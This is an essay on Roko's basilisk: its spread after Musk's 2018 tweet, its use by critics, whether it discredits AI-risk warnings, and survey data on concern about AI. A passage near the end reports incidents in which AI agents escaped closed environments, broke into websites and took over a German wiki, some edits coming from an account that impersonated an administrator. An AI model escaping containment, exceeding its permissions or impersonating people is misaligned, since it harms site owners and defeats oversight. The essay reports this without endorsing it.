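Readers who came across the basilisk by accident in May 2018 may only have learned that it existed. They may also have started thinking of it whenever somebody warned about AI, or become more or less worried about AI themselves. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a person can know the story well and find it silly without having an opinion on whether AI is dangerous.

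### How many people looked it up?

No one seems to have published figures for how many people searched for the basilisk, or opened a page about it, in the days after Musk's tweet. The closest available data is a list of the most-read Wikipedia articles for 6–12 May in The Signpost (2018), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write about the site. The article on the Met Gala came third, with 1,055,444 views. The basilisk, LessWrong, Grimes and Musk were all missing from the top ten, where the superhero Carol Danvers came last with 668,581. Their absence doesn't rule out a large rise in readers, because an article could go from 1,000 views a week to 100,000 and still be far below tenth place.

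LessWrong's usual audience was much smaller. According to *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017*, which uses data Vipul Naik obtained, the site had 52.2 million page views over those eight years, or about 18,000 a day. At that rate, LessWrong took about two months to get as many views as the Met Gala article got in its week, so even a small fraction of the gala's audience would have been a lot of new people learning about the basilisk. But the data stop sixteen months before the tweet, so they can't show whether any of those people visited LessWrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* has charts that run through 2018, but they track searches for LessWrong and views of its Wikipedia article, and somebody curious about Musk's joke would more likely have searched for the joke.

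Later that year, writers were still discovering the idea in different ways. In October, Alvy (2018), in *La extraña teoría/dilema/experimento mental del Basilisco de Roko*, described on a Spanish technology blog looking up the basilisk as soon as the "Silicon Valley" episode ended. In November, the Herald still introduced it through Musk and Grimes, using the couple as a "pop culture sorbet" before its main subject. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, added its entry, *Roko's basilisk*, only on 30 November, more than six months after the tweet but two days after Grimes released the video for "We Appreciate Power". The video had more than 400,000 views within 48 hours, and the song seems to have prompted the entry. By November 2025 the entry had 38,284 views, about fifteen a day.

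Even a sharp rise in searches can be hard to explain. In 2025, Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August and fell back the next day. In the LessWrong discussion *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, one user considered a European Commission consultation that had opened on 6 June as a possible cause, but noted that the drop in August didn't fit it very well. A jump in May 2018 would be similarly hard to explain, because HBO had broadcast Gilfoyle's speech only fifteen days before the tweet.

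The best sign that the name had spread is another pun. In September 2025, people on X noticed that the executive at the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica in charge of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses was called Rocco Basilico. One post, beginning "my name is rokos basilisk", got more than 10,000 likes in a day, and the joke works only on people who already know the name. Know Your Meme's *Why Are People Freaking Out About 'Rocco Basilico'* (2025), which had 11,692 views, explained it to everyone else. It covered Roko, Yudkowsky and the ban, but left out Grimes and Musk. Grimes's pun appeared there only as a search tag, "roccoco basilisk".

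### What the basilisk came to stand for

In August 2020, the Freethought Blogs post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* described the basilisk as "basically a meme used to mock LW [LessWrong], or tech geeks more broadly". Much of the mockery accuses these people of inventing a religion without noticing.

Beth Singler developed that idea in an academic paper, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, where she treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that resemble religion among people who may not consider themselves religious. She traces the argument's debt to older religious ones, examines the community's reaction, and argues that its members expected the superintelligence to be a being with its own purposes. She finds this significant because the same people wanted to perfect human rationality and looked down on religion, calling believers "Goddists".

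Singler drew on public writing, including Roko's post, Yudkowsky's replies, pages from LessWrong and RationalWiki, press articles, and threads from a Reddit forum devoted to the basilisk, one of them called "Slaying the Basilisk with Sitizens Mirror". This material is useful for showing how people talked about the idea and which older stories they drew on. It is much less useful for showing how many people felt that way, since someone unconcerned by the argument had little reason to start a thread about it. The article came out two weeks after the gala, but none of its sources is later than 2016, so the religious reading of the basilisk did not come from Musk's tweet.

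In 2025, reporting on the Zizians associated Roko's basilisk with a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota that reporters have linked to six deaths, including that of a US Border Patrol agent. Christopher Beam, in The New York Times, described LaSota as preoccupied with the basilisk. He quoted her blog, where she recalled becoming convinced that unfriendly AIs would band together and torture her "until the end of the universe" if she did not give up her efforts to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a benevolent AI punishes people for doing too little. The pun, which came from a music video, seems unlikely to have contributed to her fear.

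The video series The Why Files went further in 2026, advertising its episode *Roko's basilisk* as the story of an idea and "the cult it inspired". The makers also said that people were having nightmares within hours of Roko's post. But Roko mentioned only one person's nightmares, and they came before he posted. LaSota's blog is evidence that the basilisk frightened her, but not that it created the group.

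"Plaything", an April 2025 episode of the television series "Black Mirror", also refers to the basilisk. Its main character spends decades looking after a colony of digital creatures, kills a man who has tormented them, and then helps them reach into human minds everywhere. Like the people in Roko's scenario, he helps a powerful artificial mind to arrive, but he does it out of devotion to the creatures, not because they have threatened him. Neither Grimes nor Musk is involved in the story.

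Other writers apply the name "Roko's basilisk" to people who are eager to build AI. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) applies it to the investor Peter Thiel and to a "cult-like devotion" among rich technologists, who supposedly hope that funding enough research will make them digital gods. It also mentions Musk, but for his fears about "woke AI". Little of Roko's argument remains in this use except the suggestion of a cult, because he wrote about a punishment rather than the hope of a reward.

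Albert Burneko's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, published in Defector on 9 September 2026, compares warnings about AI to the basilisk. Two people from the AI company Anthropic had just written on Twitter that AI might kill everyone, and one of them put the chance above 10% within a decade. The other, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, but Burneko complained that most people who make such predictions keep building the thing they fear. He thinks they want the public to stop asking whether to build AI and ask only how. The basilisk, in his view, similarly persuades people to treat an imagined future as settled and to obey it in advance. He explains the thought experiment at some length but doesn't mention the pun, Grimes or Musk.

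This gets Roko's argument backwards. Roko's AI makes its threat because its arrival depends on what people do, and he wanted them to build something else. Burneko believes that people can decide together not to permit a dangerous technology, and Roko's position is closer to that than Burneko seems to realise. Burneko's charge against the industry doesn't need the basilisk, and part of it was doubtful when he made it. He wrote that the alarmists inside the industry overwhelmingly did not want AI development halted or slowed, but on the same day Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, described increasingly concerned researchers calling for that.

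Michael Marshall criticises a related idea in *Our universe is not just a computer simulation*, published in The Skeptic on 12 October 2026. He begins with Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon, older puzzles about whether the world is real, before turning to the technology billionaires who believe that everyone lives in a simulation. Roko's argument also involves simulation, since the AI punishes simulated copies of people, but someone could believe in such copies and still think that our own universe is real.

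Critics with opposite complaints can therefore use the same name. Some use it to criticize people who fear AI, others to criticize people who are eager to build it, and Burneko to criticize people who are both. The name has come to stand for a type of person more than for any particular claim about AI. Burneko's list of those who enjoy the idea includes "hyper-rationalists", effective altruists and "tech-industry guys", groups that disagree about a lot.

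### Does the basilisk discredit the warnings?

Carl Brown, of the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, thinks the episode is a reason to doubt warnings about AI. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes him pointing out that the basilisk started on Yudkowsky's forum, and that Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. The book predicts human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence. Brown concedes that some people worried about AI reject every version of the basilisk, but says the story still shows what powers they attribute to a superintelligence. The blogger adds that the basilisk is the story of "a vengeful God casting you into hell", told by people who believe in magic and call themselves rationalists.

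A related point comes from Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which has close ties to LessWrong. Speaking about the Zizians, she said that expecting AI to either bring utopia or kill everybody is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". She was describing the effect such a belief can have on a group, whether or not the belief is correct.

The usual warning about AI is that a very capable system may pursue goals its builders did not intend and harm people in its way, which is closer to Musk's anthill than to the basilisk. The Freethought Blogs author counts at least four premises behind the basilisk that are nearly unique to LessWrong. Most of them have no role in the usual warning.

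| Premise | Roko's basilisk | The usual warning |
|---|---|---|
| People may build an AI far more capable than themselves | Needed | Needed |
| They may fail to give it the goals they intended | Not needed, as the AI is benevolent | Needed |
| The AI's choice is linked to predictions made before it existed, as in TDT | Needed | Not needed |
| People today know enough to make those predictions | Needed | Not needed |
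| A simulation of a person is that person | Needed to punish the dead | Not needed |

Someone can reject the last three premises and be just as worried about AI. Brown took his description of the basilisk from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*. Its title comes from Yudkowsky's summary of the ordinary worry, that the AI neither hates nor loves people but can use their atoms for something else. An AI that is indifferent to people is unlikely to act like a vengeful God.

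The premise about simulations, which the blogger at West Coast Stat Views finds especially ridiculous, may undermine the basilisk. Under the Freethought Blogs post, the commenter Owlmirror noted that the AI is supposed to punish people because others died while the world waited for it. But an AI that could recreate the dead accurately enough to punish them could also bring back everyone who died during the delay, so it would have no reason to punish. Without that ability, it couldn't punish the dead at all. Owlmirror then saw a gap in this argument, since the AI might be able to copy only people who were still alive when it arrived or whose brains had been preserved. Anyone who had died without leaving a copy would still be safe.

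A better version of the criticism concerns trust. Most people can't check technical arguments about AI, so they can reasonably ask how good the judgement of the people giving the warnings has been. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, presents the history of Yudkowsky's community under headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky’s Apostles", and says it matters because former members are now "asking for public trust on AI". The basilisk is fair evidence here, though more about how Yudkowsky handled a forum than about what the forum believed, since other users rejected Roko's argument from the start. It also matters less as more people give the warnings. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio had made their reputations in AI research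 long before most people had heard of LessWrong.

### Did anyone become more or less worried?

Brown also says that outsiders who hear about the basilisk, even with a warning not to take it seriously, keep the impression of an impossibly powerful AI, and that this "colors their ideas about AI thereafter". He may be right, but he gives no measurements, and the opposite effect is about as easy to imagine. Someone who first heard of the subject through a joke about a pop star's video might find later warnings harder to take seriously.

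Experiments give his suggestion some support. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more. But those headlines were serious, while in May 2018 most people came across the basilisk as an odd detail in a story about a celebrity couple. An effect on survey answers may also fade long before people next think about AI.

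About a month after the gala, between 6 and 14 June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Zhang and Dafoe asked how machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical human would affect humanity. Of the respondents, 12% expected the effect to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction, and another 22% expected it to be bad on balance, while 21% expected it to be good on balance and 5% extremely good.

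These figures describe opinion after the tweet, so they can't show a change without answers to the same question from April 2018. Even with a matching survey, the pun's effect would probably have been too small to detect. If the coverage had made a million American adults more worried, the national figure would have risen by 0.4 percentage points, since the United States had roughly 250 million adults. A million is a generous guess, given that the Met Gala's Wikipedia article had about a million views that week. A survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the coverage would have had to make about five million adults more worried before such a survey could begin to detect the effect.

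In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported that November. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12% from 2018, because Zhang and Dafoe asked what people expected to happen, while Quinnipiac asked what concerned them, and people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

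Concern about AI may well have grown, but people had far more obvious reasons for it than the pun. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and millions of people began using a capable AI. Hinton, Bengio and other experts issued their warnings the following year. By September 2026, according to Moody, AI agents had escaped their closed environments in three major incidents and taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for working on their tasks. Some of their edits came from an account that copied an administrator's name, with a Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin letter. The press covered the incidents heavily, though Moody objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word makes software sound like a person. Coxon resigned on 8 September. Eight days later, Duncan guessed that if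 a reader had only recently started to worry about AI, the resignation was probably the reason.
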